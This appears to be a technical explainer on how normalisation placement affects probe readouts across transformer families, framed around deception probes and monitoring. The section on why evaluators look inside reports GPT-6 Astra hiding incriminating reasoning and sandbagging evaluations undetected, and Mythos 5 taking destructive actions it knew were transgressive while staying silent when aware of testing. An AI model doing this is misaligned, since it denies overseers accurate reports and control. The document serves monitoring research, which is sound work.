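# Comparing interpretability readouts across transformer architectures

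## What is read out of a transformer, and what does normalisation do?

An interpretability readout is any quantity that researchers compute from a neural network's internal activations and take as evidence of what the network represents. In work on language models, the most common readout is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "this answer is deceptive", from the vectors a model produces while it processes text. Researchers train the probe without changing the model's weights. Nearly all large language models are transformers, but they differ between model families, which are groups of models from one developer that share an architecture, a tokenizer and a training recipe. Families differ in where they apply normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, so readouts with the same name can come from rather different vectors in two families.

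Suppose an evaluator trains a deception probe on each of two models from different developers. On held-out test conversations, the probe scores 0.95 on one model and 0.85 on the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The first model may be easier to monitor, but the gap could also come from where in each model she took the vectors, the size of those vectors, test conversations that one model happened to make easy, or the probe itself. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried several probe designs on the open-weight model Kimi K3 to detect steps where an agent pursued a hidden side task. An average of simple linear probes, each reading one layer at one token, scored 0.89. Two designs that combine many layers and tokens scored 0.98, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the evaluator's two models. On the other larger models in the study, the designs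 scored within 0.05 of one another, so the effect of changing the probe also depends on the model.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer usually contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens (only from earlier ones, in models that write text from left to right), and the feed-forward sublayer, often called the MLP, works on each token separately. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

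$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{FeedForward}(h)$$

These two lines leave out normalisation, which families insert at different points.

Researchers call the running vector $h$ the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, it holds little more than the token's identity. By the last layer, it holds the model's prediction, which a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

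Reading the stream requires choosing a read site: a layer, a point within the layer, a side of the normalisation, and a token position. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) read the stream after every change to it. This gives two vectors per layer in a model that runs attention and then the feed-forward sublayer, but one in a model that runs them in parallel. "The residual stream at layer 10" can therefore mean either of two vectors in the first kind of model and only one in the second. For BERT-base, an older model with twelve layers, they obtained 26 vectors per token, counting those before the first layer.

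### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Every sublayer adds to the stream, so nothing in the two lines above keeps its size steady. Normalisation does that job. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version now known as LayerNorm, at first mainly for recurrent networks. In the modern notation of *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), for a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

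$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2, \qquad \text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

Subtracting the mean $\mu$ centres the coordinates on zero, and dividing by the spread $\sigma$ brings every vector to the same size. The gain $\gamma$ then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and the shift $\beta$ adds a learned amount to each. The constant $\epsilon$, around one millionth, only prevents division by zero. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from this one token's vector, so other tokens and other texts in the batch don't affect the result.

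Most recent families use a simpler operation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the rescaling in LayerNorm does the useful work and that the centring is dispensable. Their RMSNorm divides by the root-mean-square size of the vector and stops there:

$$\text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}$$

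RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and, in its usual form, has no learned shift. In the paper that introduced it, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm on the tasks tested and cut running time by 7% to 64%.

Consider vectors with two coordinates, with every gain set to 1, every shift set to 0, and $\epsilon$ ignored. The root-mean-square size of (2, 0) is √(4/2), or about 1.41, and that of (20, 0) is √(400/2), or about 14.1. Dividing each vector by its own size gives about (1.41, 0) in both cases, so the difference in length is lost.

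| Input | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| (20, 0) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| (5, 3) | (1, −1) | (1.21, 0.73) |

No sublayer or probe that sees only the output can tell whether the input was (2, 0) or (20, 0). The tenfold difference in length is gone, and a learned gain cannot bring it back, because it multiplies both vectors by the same numbers. LayerNorm also merges (5, 3) with the other two, since (5, 3) is just (2, 0) with 3 added to each coordinate, and centring removes whatever all coordinates have in common. (Two coordinates make LayerNorm look harsher than it is: only a sign survives. With thousands of coordinates it removes the mean and the size and keeps the rest.)

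Multiplying a vector by any positive number multiplies its RMS by the same number, so the factor cancels when RMSNorm divides the vector by its RMS. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that the output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid around the origin, whose shape depends only on the gain. When all gains are 1, the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so every normalised vector in a model 4,096 coordinates wide has length 64.

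If the un-normalised vector stays in the stream, its length still affects the model's computation, because an update of a given size can turn a longer vector less. Suppose a sublayer adds (0, 2). The vector (2, 0) becomes (2, 2), which RMSNorm sends to (1, 1), so the direction turns by 45 degrees. The vector (20, 0) becomes (20, 2), which RMSNorm sends to about (1.41, 0.14), so the direction turns by less than six degrees. Only a readout taken before normalisation preserves the vector's length.

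### Probes, words and directions

The linear probe is the simplest trained readout. It takes an activation vector $h$ from a chosen read site and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from fitting labelled examples, and $p$ is the estimated probability of, say, deception. For a typical recipe, take *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026): run prompts with honest and deceptive responses through a model, save the residual stream at the last token of the response for every layer, fit one probe per layer, and report the best layer. On the 1B-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 this gave a score of 0.999 at layer 8 of 26.

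That score, like the evaluator's 0.95 and 0.85, is an AUROC (area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve). Draw one positive case and one negative case at random. The AUROC is the probability that the positive case gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

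If three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.3, the probe scores the deceptive answer higher in five of the six deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten, or adding 100 to each, leaves it unchanged.

Readouts into vocabulary words need no labels. The logit lens takes the unembedding, which turns the final residual stream into scores over the vocabulary, and applies it to an earlier layer to see which words score highest. It assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, and it tends to produce gibberish in early layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations*, corrects for this with the average linear effect of a layer on the final one. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer,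 such as "halfway" and "done", which ranked high at intermediate layers while the model counted to five. The J-lens remains noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and it can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, unless it is extended.

Researchers use attributions and directions to find where in the model something comes from and whether the model uses it. In a design that never rescales the residual stream between layers, the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus every sublayer's update. The dot product of an update with a chosen direction, such as a probe's $w$ or the vector for one vocabulary word, measures how much that sublayer contributed along the direction. Once a normalisation step rescales the terms, the final vector is no longer a simple sum of the updates. Researchers can also edit the activation along the direction and observe the output. *Chain-of-Thought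 Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes one such edit, which replaces the component along a probe's direction with its average over the cases used for fitting. A probe's accuracy shows that information is present at a read site, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention like this.

### Why evaluators look inside at all

Developers monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. This is far simpler than interpreting a model's internals, but it is becoming less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without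 being detected. These results come largely from tests with such instructions, and Astra was better behaved overall, but OpenAI concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond the chain of thought. Anthropic already uses some such techniques to assess its model Mythos 5. Its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that some of its destructive actions are transgressive while it carries them out, and that it does not always say so when it is aware of being tested.

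Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal in transcripts with identical structure. Only one model had the goal and was therefore lying, but both used the same words, so the text could not show which one it was, even in principle.

Gao points out that an activation is a fixed function of the model's input, so given the model and the complete input, it carries no further information. An ideal reader of the text could do as well as a probe. On this view, a probe's advantage is practical, since it may need less data or computing than a text monitor. The argument does not apply to the two denials, because the models' weights differ and the transcript does not include them. This exception matters for comparisons across families, where the weights always differ.

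### What "comparable" can mean

Calling two readouts comparable can mean that they measure the same thing, that their numbers are on the same scale, or that equal scores predict the same behaviour.

It is hard to establish that two probes measure the same thing, even when they share a training label. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight* tested one model, DeepSeek-14B, on 200 code-security tasks. It fed the model's own earlier reasoning back in as fixed text, averaged the activations over the first 256 reasoning tokens and trained probes on them. Classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, and the probes' advantage over text was no larger on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a different model, DeepSeek-70B. A probe like this may only be detecting the wording. By contrast, the Gemma 3 probe in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* beat a text-only baseline by 0.442. If an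 evaluator's two models differ in this way, probes with the same name track vocabulary in one model and something more internal in the other. Normalisation can produce a milder version of the same problem, because a probe on the raw stream can use a vector's length, which is unavailable to a probe on the normalised vector.

The score $w\cdot h+b$ depends on the size of $h$, so with the same weights, a model with larger residual-stream activations gives more extreme scores. This difference in scale doesn't affect the AUROC, but it matters when setting an alarm threshold. Thresholds are fragile even within one model. Gao monitored an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B for signs that it would obey instructions planted by an attacker. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. With other monitors,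 thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0%. (Gao labels the test insufficient because it had fewer than the 40 positive cases required in advance.) If a threshold can miss by this much between calibration and test on one model, using it on another model family without recalibration looks unwise.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, and then on 13 models trained for the study to lie about a hidden behaviour. For detectors that use activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, with chance at 0.5) fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on the corresponding base models to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on most of these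 trained models by using more training data and larger probes, so the drop is not inherent to activations. Still, a high score on prompted lies is weak evidence by itself that a detector will catch trained ones.

Recalibration does not settle the other two questions. Even if the evaluator gives each model its own threshold, so that both probes raise false alarms on 5% of honest answers, a probe may still be responding to the wording or fail on other kinds of lies. Gao grades the claims a probe result can support by the evidence they require. Good ranking on held-out cases shows that a model's activations make some information accessible. A claim of predictive value also requires the probe to beat a competitive baseline given the same observable information at the same moment. A claim that the probe works as an alarm requires an independently set threshold and error rates measured under realistic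 conditions. By this standard, the scores of 0.95 and 0.85 support only the accessibility claim for either model.

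## Where do model families put normalisation, and which vectors can be read?

Normalisation can be added to the plain residual stream update, $h \leftarrow h + F(h)$, in three places: on the input to the sublayer $F$, on its output, or on the stream after the addition. Model families combine these placements differently, and each combination leaves a different set of vectors for a probe to read. In the equations below, $N$ is LayerNorm or RMSNorm and $F$ is either sublayer. Unless noted otherwise, each equation applies twice per block, first with attention and then with the feed-forward sublayer.

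### The block equations

The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream itself after each addition, a design called post-norm:

$$h \leftarrow N\big(h + F(h)\big)$$

BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and DeBERTa follow this design, according to Vigneaux and colleagues. The un-normalised sum exists only inside the update, and every later step uses the normalised vector.

Pre-norm moves the normalisation to the sublayer's input:

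$$h \leftarrow h + F\big(N(h)\big)$$

In a pre-norm model, each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream itself is left unnormalised. After the last block, a final normalisation prepares the stream for the unembedding. Vigneaux and colleagues class GPT-2 and ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, as pre-norm. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare several placements of normalisation in *Peri-LN* and give Llama 3 as their example of pre-norm.

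OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, uses output norm. Here the sublayer reads the raw stream, and the normalisation acts on its update before the addition:

$$h \leftarrow h + N\big(F(h)\big)$$

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) call this "reordered norm" in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Their printed equation for the feed-forward step uses the block's original input instead of the stream after attention. Read literally, the equation would run the attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel, but nothing else in their description suggests this, so the input term is probably a misprint.

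Google's Gemma 2 normalises on both sides of the sublayer, a design called double norm:

$$h \leftarrow h + N\big(F(N(h))\big)$$

Kim and colleagues coined the name Peri-LN for this layout. Their own version also normalises the token embedding before the first block.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero contains a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. It uses DeepNorm, a variant of post-norm that multiplies the old stream by a constant before adding the update:

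$$h \leftarrow N\big(\alpha h + F(h)\big), \qquad \alpha = (2L)^{1/4}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. For Leela's 15 layers, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give $\alpha \approx 2.34$.

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, is pre-norm but runs its two sublayers in parallel. A single equation covers the whole block:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}\big(N(h)\big) + \text{FeedForward}\big(N(h)\big)$$

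Both sublayers read the same normalised copy, so the feed-forward sublayer cannot use what attention has just brought in from other tokens.

| Design | Models | Vectors available at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa | Normalised stream; raw update; briefly, the un-normalised sum |
| DeepNorm | Leela | As post-norm, with the old stream weighted by α in the sum |
| Pre-norm | GPT-2, ModernBERT, Llama 3 | Raw stream; normalised copy; raw update |
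| Parallel pre-norm | GPT-J | Raw stream, once per block; one shared normalised copy; two raw updates |
| Output norm | OLMo 2 | Raw stream, which is also the sublayer's input; update before and after normalisation |
| Double norm | Gemma 2 | Raw stream; normalised copy; update before and after normalisation |

Normalisation can differ between versions of the same model family. The first OLMo models normalised inputs, using a LayerNorm with no learned parameters, and OLMo 2 switched to normalising outputs with RMSNorm. A probing result for "OLMo" therefore needs a version number. Qwen's models reportedly use pre-norm, and Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 reportedly keep their predecessors' layouts. An evaluator should confirm this in the released code of the exact model before choosing a read site.

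### Two designs called post-norm

Some papers also use "post-norm" for output norm, because both place the normalisation after the sublayer. BERT's post-norm normalises the sum of the stream and the update, which resets the length of the whole stream at every step, whereas OLMo 2's output norm normalises only the update, so the stream can keep growing.

"Peri-LN" has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues say that Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use the same strategy, but according to Walsh and colleagues' equations, OLMo 2 does not normalise the inputs to its sublayers. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues treat OLMo 2 as a variant. It normalises the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to determine which tokens to draw on, and they argue that this has much the same effect as normalising attention's input. That argument does not cover the feed-forward sublayer, which has no queries or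 keys.

So the name alone is weak evidence about what a paper measured. The equation shows whether the stream is normalised. It is if $N$ encloses the whole sum, but not if $N$ encloses only $F$.

### One update, worked through

In this example, the stream has two coordinates, (3, 4), and the sublayer's raw output is (6, −2). The normalisation is RMSNorm with every gain set to 1.

Pre-norm adds the update (6, −2) to (3, 4), which gives (9, 2). Post-norm divides that sum by its root-mean-square size, √((81 + 4)/2) or about 6.52, which gives (1.38, 0.31). Output norm divides the update by its own root-mean-square size, √((36 + 4)/2) or about 4.47, which gives (1.34, −0.45), and then adds the result to (3, 4) to get (4.34, 3.55).

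| Design | This sublayer reads | Stream afterwards | Next sublayer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | (0.85, 1.13) | (9, 2) | (1.38, 0.31) |
| Post-norm | (3, 4) | (1.38, 0.31) | (1.38, 0.31) |
| DeepNorm, α = 2.34 | (3, 4) | (1.23, 0.70) | (1.23, 0.70) |
| Output norm | (3, 4) | (4.34, 3.55) | (4.34, 3.55) |
| Double norm | (0.85, 1.13) | (4.34, 3.55) | (1.09, 0.90) |

(Holding the raw output at (6, −2) is artificial, since a sublayer that reads (0.85, 1.13) would normally produce something different from one that reads (3, 4). A post-norm stream with gain 1 would also never have arrived as long as (3, 4). And real gains differ from 1, so a trained model can enlarge or shrink each coordinate after normalising.)

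In the pre-norm model, the next sublayer receives (1.38, 0.31), which is exactly the stream of the post-norm model. No sublayer receives (9, 2) itself. When an evaluator probes the stream in both BERT and GPT-2, the next sublayer therefore uses the probed vector directly in BERT but only after rescaling in GPT-2. At this single step, the nearest counterpart to BERT's stream is the normalised copy of GPT-2's stream.

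The match doesn't last, because the models add the next update to vectors of different lengths, and the longer vector turns less. Suppose the next raw update is (0, 2). The pre-norm stream goes from (9, 2) to (9, 4), a turn of about 11 degrees. The post-norm stream goes from (1.38, 0.31) to (1.38, 2.31) before normalisation, a turn of about 47 degrees.

In the output-norm model, the next sublayer receives (4.34, 3.55) with its length unchanged. OLMo 2 normalises the queries and keys, which cancels the effect of that length on which tokens attention selects. The equations contain no such step for the values, the vectors that attention copies from the selected tokens, or for the input of the feed-forward sublayer. So a probe that uses length in OLMo 2's raw stream is using information that the next sublayer also receives, unlike in Llama 3 or Gemma 2.

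In this example, output norm and double norm leave the same stream, so a reader can't tell them apart from the stream alone. They differ only in the vector that goes into the next sublayer.

### Counting the read sites

Vigneaux and colleagues call each successive state of the residual stream a checkpoint. By their count, a sequential model with $L$ blocks usually has $2L + 2$ checkpoints: the bare token embedding, the embedding after the model adds position information or applies a first normalisation, and two for each block. GPT-2-base has 12 blocks and therefore 26 checkpoints, while ModernBERT-base has 22 blocks and 46 checkpoints.

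GPT-J has $L + 1$ checkpoints, or 29 for its 28 blocks. Each block changes the stream only once, and the embedding adds only one more checkpoint because GPT-J handles position inside attention and does not normalise its embeddings. A sequential model that shares those last two features has $2L + 1$ checkpoints, so the 7B version of OLMo 2, with 32 blocks, has 65.

Checkpoint 10, counting the bare embedding as zero, comes after attention in GPT-2-base's fifth block, but after the whole of GPT-J's tenth block. Someone who numbers only the outputs of complete blocks would use "layer 10" for what Vigneaux and colleagues call checkpoint 21 in GPT-2-base. (Software libraries add off-by-one differences of their own.)

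Results in the same paper show how much the numbering matters. Its probes for syntax worked best in block eight of both GPT-2-base and GPT-J, just after attention in GPT-2-base and at the end of the block in GPT-J. Counted in checkpoints, the peaks are at 16 and 8 respectively, which makes it look as if GPT-J reaches the same point in half the steps. The peaks come about 63% of the way through GPT-2-base and 29% of the way through GPT-J. All these numbers are correct, but if a paper reports only "layer 8", readers can't tell which numbering it uses.

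Researchers can also save fewer vectors than the architecture offers. DeBERTa-v3-base has 12 blocks, like BERT-base, but Vigneaux and colleagues saved only 13 vectors from it, one embedding vector and the output of each complete block. This halves the number of candidates in a search for the best layer, which could slightly lower the best score.

Checkpoints also exclude vectors that are not states of the stream. Each of the 24 sublayers in GPT-2-base has a normalised input and a raw update, which adds 48 vectors per token to the 26 checkpoints. A double-norm model of the same depth would have another 24, since each update exists before and after normalisation. An evaluator has more chances to find a high score in a family with more sites to read, so a comparison that reports only the best site should account for the number of sites.

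### How the stream grows with depth

Post-norm bounds the stream's length. Pre-norm does not, and in practice pre-norm streams usually grow. The classic measurements are on GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. Between layers 5 and 41, the length of its stream increases by about 4.5% per layer, or nearly fivefold overall. This growth alone would scale a fixed probe's $w \cdot h$ by the same factor. The start-of-text token follows a different curve, so averages over tokens should exclude it.

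Every sublayer in GPT-2-XL reads a copy of the residual stream scaled to a standard size, so a longer stream does not by itself produce longer updates. The updates still grow with depth, and the attention weights grow at about the same rate, which suggests that the model has learned to write larger vectors in later layers. One guess is that this helps because old information is difficult to erase. To cancel a vector exactly, a sublayer would need the stream's length, which normalisation has removed. It is easier to write new information at a larger size, which makes the old information count for less after the next normalisation. This growth in stream length is common, but in some other pre-norm models the length falls over part of the network.

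Kim and colleagues compared normalisation placements under more controlled conditions. They trained post-norm, pre-norm and double-norm models of 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, with five random seeds per setting, and measured the activations on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Before training, the variance of a pre-norm stream rises roughly linearly with depth. After training, it rises exponentially, to very large values. The variance of the post-norm stream stays nearly constant throughout, and that of the double-norm stream grows moderately.

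The double-norm result follows from the block equation. If each normalised update has a variance of about $\beta_0$ and is roughly uncorrelated with the stream, then

$$\text{Var}(h_{\text{new}}) \approx \text{Var}(h) + \beta_0$$

so the variance increases by a fixed amount at every step. With a starting variance of 1 and $\beta_0 = 1$, the 48 sublayers of a 24-block model bring the variance to 49 and the typical size of a coordinate to 7. Size then grows with the square root of depth, and doubling it again would take about 150 more sublayers. Growth of 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2-XL, doubles the length every 16 layers or so, however deep the model already is. In real double-norm models the learned gains change $\beta_0$ from one layer to the next, so 7 is an illustration and not a prediction for Gemma 2.

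The same growth affects how much neighbouring layers differ. Kim and colleagues measured the angle between activations at different layers of their trained 400-million-parameter models and found that activations were most similar across layers in the pre-norm model. They suggest that this happens because each update is small relative to the stream, whose norm has grown so large. If they are right, similar probe scores at several successive layers of a pre-norm model are partly a product of the architecture, and an evaluator shouldn't count them as independent confirmations.

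These models are small by current standards, but the experiments held the data and most training settings fixed, which comparisons between commercial families cannot do. The results support a claim about how the residual stream typically grows in each design, but an evaluator still has to measure its actual size in a particular Llama or Gemma model. The average can also mislead, because a few coordinates with huge values, known as massive activations, sometimes account for most of a vector's length.

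Developers chose among these designs mainly to keep training stable. Post-norm can weaken the gradients that reach the early layers of a deep network. Pre-norm lets those gradients through but allows activations to grow, and normalising the updates limits that growth. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, three of the five pre-norm runs at 3.2 billion parameters diverged, while none of the double-norm runs did. Walsh and colleagues adopted output norm in OLMo 2 after it improved stability in experiments, and DeepNorm was designed to make deep post-norm models trainable.

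### Models with several residual streams

All the designs so far carry one running vector per token. Hyper-connections replace it with $n$ parallel vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $X$. A sublayer then updates all of them at once:

$$X \leftarrow BX + C\,F(AX)$$

Here $A$ blends the $n$ streams into one vector of ordinary width as the sublayer's input, $C$ distributes the sublayer's output over the streams, and $B$ mixes the streams with each other. *mHC* (2025), from DeepSeek-AI, introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which require the entries of $B$ to be non-negative and each row and column of $B$ to sum to 1. This prevents the mixing step from enlarging the streams.

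*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models that use mHC, one with 1.6 trillion parameters and one with 284 billion. Their $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend partly on the current contents of the streams, so two tokens at the same layer can have different blends.

With several streams, "the residual stream at layer 10" is ambiguous even when the layer and the point within it are fixed. Suppose a token has two streams, (3, 4) and (1, 0), and $A$ gives each a weight of 0.5. The sublayer reads (2, 2), which matches neither stream. An evaluator could train a probe on one stream, on all the streams concatenated, on their sum, or on the blend that the sublayer reads, and each would be a different vector.

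The sum has one attractive property. Because each column of $B$ sums to 1, mixing moves material between the streams but leaves their total unchanged. Writing $s$ for the sum of the streams and $c$ for the sum of the entries of $C$, the update becomes

$$s \leftarrow s + c\,F(AX)$$

This has the form of an ordinary residual stream in which each update is multiplied by its own weight, so the sum is a reasonable first choice for comparison with a single-stream model, though this follows from the algebra, not from an experiment. (DeepSeek-V4 computes $B$ with a 20-round procedure, so the columns of $B$ sum to 1 only approximately.) The sum also discards any information about which stream held what.

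Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Ablate and Rescue* that this information could matter. They trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model with four streams and released it for study, noting that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. To test whether the streams were interchangeable, they zeroed two at a given layer, measured how far the model's predictions moved, and then restored one. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 reversed about 82% of the change in predictions on average, and restoring stream 1 reversed about 67%. The two streams' representations were fairly similar by a standard measure, so a probe might do equally well on both even if the model relied more on one. However, the model was weak, and passed the check that it knew the answer on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. How far the result carries over to a model the size of DeepSeek-V4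 is unknown.

Other evidence suggests that a single stream may sometimes be enough. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) cites a study by Alimaskina and colleagues, which found that interpretable features concentrate in one dominant stream and that $B$ often stays close to the identity matrix, so the streams barely mix. The fine-tuning paper also reports near-independent streams in some layers of its own models, but thorough mixing in others. It applies the logit lens to each stream separately and disables streams one at a time to see which affect the answer. Both tests take little work, and together they are a sensible minimum before reporting a result from "the" residual stream of an mHC model.

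### Models that attend to earlier layers

Attention residuals, which the developers of the Kimi models proposed, do away with the simple running sum. The motivation is the growth that Kim and colleagues measured. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, a pre-norm stream adds every layer's output with the same weight, so as the stream gets longer, the share of any one layer shrinks. With attention residuals, each layer instead chooses how to weight what came before. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $l$ as

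$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the token's embedding, every later $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and sum to 1. (In this scheme each sublayer counts as a layer.) The weights come from comparing a learned vector for layer $l$ with a normalised copy of each earlier output, so they vary from token to token. The layer then normalises $a_l$ and computes its own output from it.

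If all the weights were equal, $a_l$ would be the running sum divided by the number of terms, and the normalisation that follows would cancel the division, so pre-norm is the special case with equal weights. The further the trained weights are from equal, the less $a_l$ resembles a residual stream. In a pre-norm model, subtracting the stream before a layer from the stream after it gives exactly that layer's update. Subtracting $a_{10}$ from $a_{11}$ does not isolate a single layer's update, because the two layers may weight all the earlier outputs differently.

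Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so a variant that uses less groups the layers. Within a group, outputs accumulate in a partial sum, and each layer attends to that sum and to the finished totals of earlier groups. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes a rival design, points out that the partial sum resets to zero at every group boundary, so the model must rebuild its state from the weighted combination alone.

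*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses this grouped version, with four transformer blocks, or eight sublayers, per group. A tool that saves the partial sum as if it were the residual stream would record the outputs of eight sublayers at the end of a group, but only one sublayer's output a step later. A probe could lose most of its signal across that boundary, even though the next layer still has access to everything that came before. The weighted input $a_l$ avoids this reset and corresponds more closely to the residual stream of a pre-norm model.

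## Does a probe find the same thing before and after normalisation?

In a pre-norm model, an evaluator can train a probe on the raw residual stream or on the normalised copy that the next sublayer reads. For a linear probe, the choice matters in principle only because normalisation divides each token's vector by its size. The probe can learn the equivalent of the other normalisation steps.

### What a linear probe can absorb

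Suppose a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ reads the output of LayerNorm. Substituting the definition of LayerNorm, ignoring $\epsilon$ and collecting terms gives

$$w\cdot\text{LayerNorm}(x)+b=\frac{w'\cdot x}{\sigma(x)}+b'$$

$$w'_i=\gamma_i w_i-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\gamma_j w_j,\qquad b'=b+w\cdot\beta$$

The weights now include the gain $\gamma$ and have their average subtracted to account for the centring, while the offset includes the shift $\beta$. The new weights and offset are the same for every token, so a probe on the raw stream could learn them directly. But $\sigma(x)$ differs from token to token, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about GPT-2, where the rest of LayerNorm is a fixed linear map plus a constant once the division is done. With RMSNorm, the probe usually has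 to absorb only the gain.

A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -5$ scores the vector (2, 0) at −3 and (20, 0) at +15 on the raw stream, giving probabilities of about 0.05 and almost 1. As in the earlier example, RMSNorm turns both vectors into (1.41, 0), so any probe applied after it must give them the same score, which is −3.59 for this probe.

Normalisation can also make a distinction available to a linear probe. Suppose (10, 0) is a positive case and (10, 10) and (10, −10) are negative ones. The positive vector is halfway between the negative ones, so any linear probe on the raw stream gives it the average of their scores and can't rank it above both. After RMSNorm the three vectors are (1.41, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1.2$ separates them. So a linear probe can find some distinctions only before normalisation and others only after it.

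How much this matters depends on how much $\sigma(x)$ varies across tokens. If it were the same for every token at a read site, the probe's weights could absorb the division as well.

### What the length carries

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured vector lengths at the last prompt token in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more in Gemma 2, perhaps because of its different normalisation. Whether a probe reads the vector before or after normalisation could therefore matter more for Gemma.

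They then trained three probes for each model on each truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment dataset: one on the raw vector, one on the same vector scaled to unit length, and one on the length alone. In every model, including Gemma, the unit-length probe performed similarly to the raw one, while the length-only probe performed near chance. Scaling to unit length is RMSNorm without the learned gain, apart from a constant factor, so this tests the one operation that a linear probe can't absorb. For concepts like these, the direction of the vector carries nearly all the information about the label.

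But the length still affects what the model does. Aparin and Gaintseva also steered the models by pushing activations towards a concept during generation. When the push was strong, letting the vector grow by up to 20% reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* found that, in GPT-2, the standard deviation LayerNorm divides by works rather like an if-then condition on token positions. A toxicity probe that reads only length would miss both effects.

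Whether to probe before or after normalisation depends on the question. To find out what the next sublayer can use, the evaluator should probe that sublayer's input, which is the normalised copy in GPT-2 and the raw stream in OLMo 2. To find out whether a signal is likely to last, she needs the raw vector, because its length affects how large later updates must be to outweigh the signal.

It is better to store the raw vector, because anyone with the model's weights can compute the normalised copy from it, but not the reverse.

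### Retrained probes on both sides

Vigneaux and colleagues ran the direct comparison on GPT-2-base, using structural probes. These probes test whether the distances between word vectors reflect grammar. In "the dog chased a cat", a grammatical tree links "dog" to "chased" and "chased" to "cat", so "dog" and "cat" are two links apart. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes squared distances approximate these counts:

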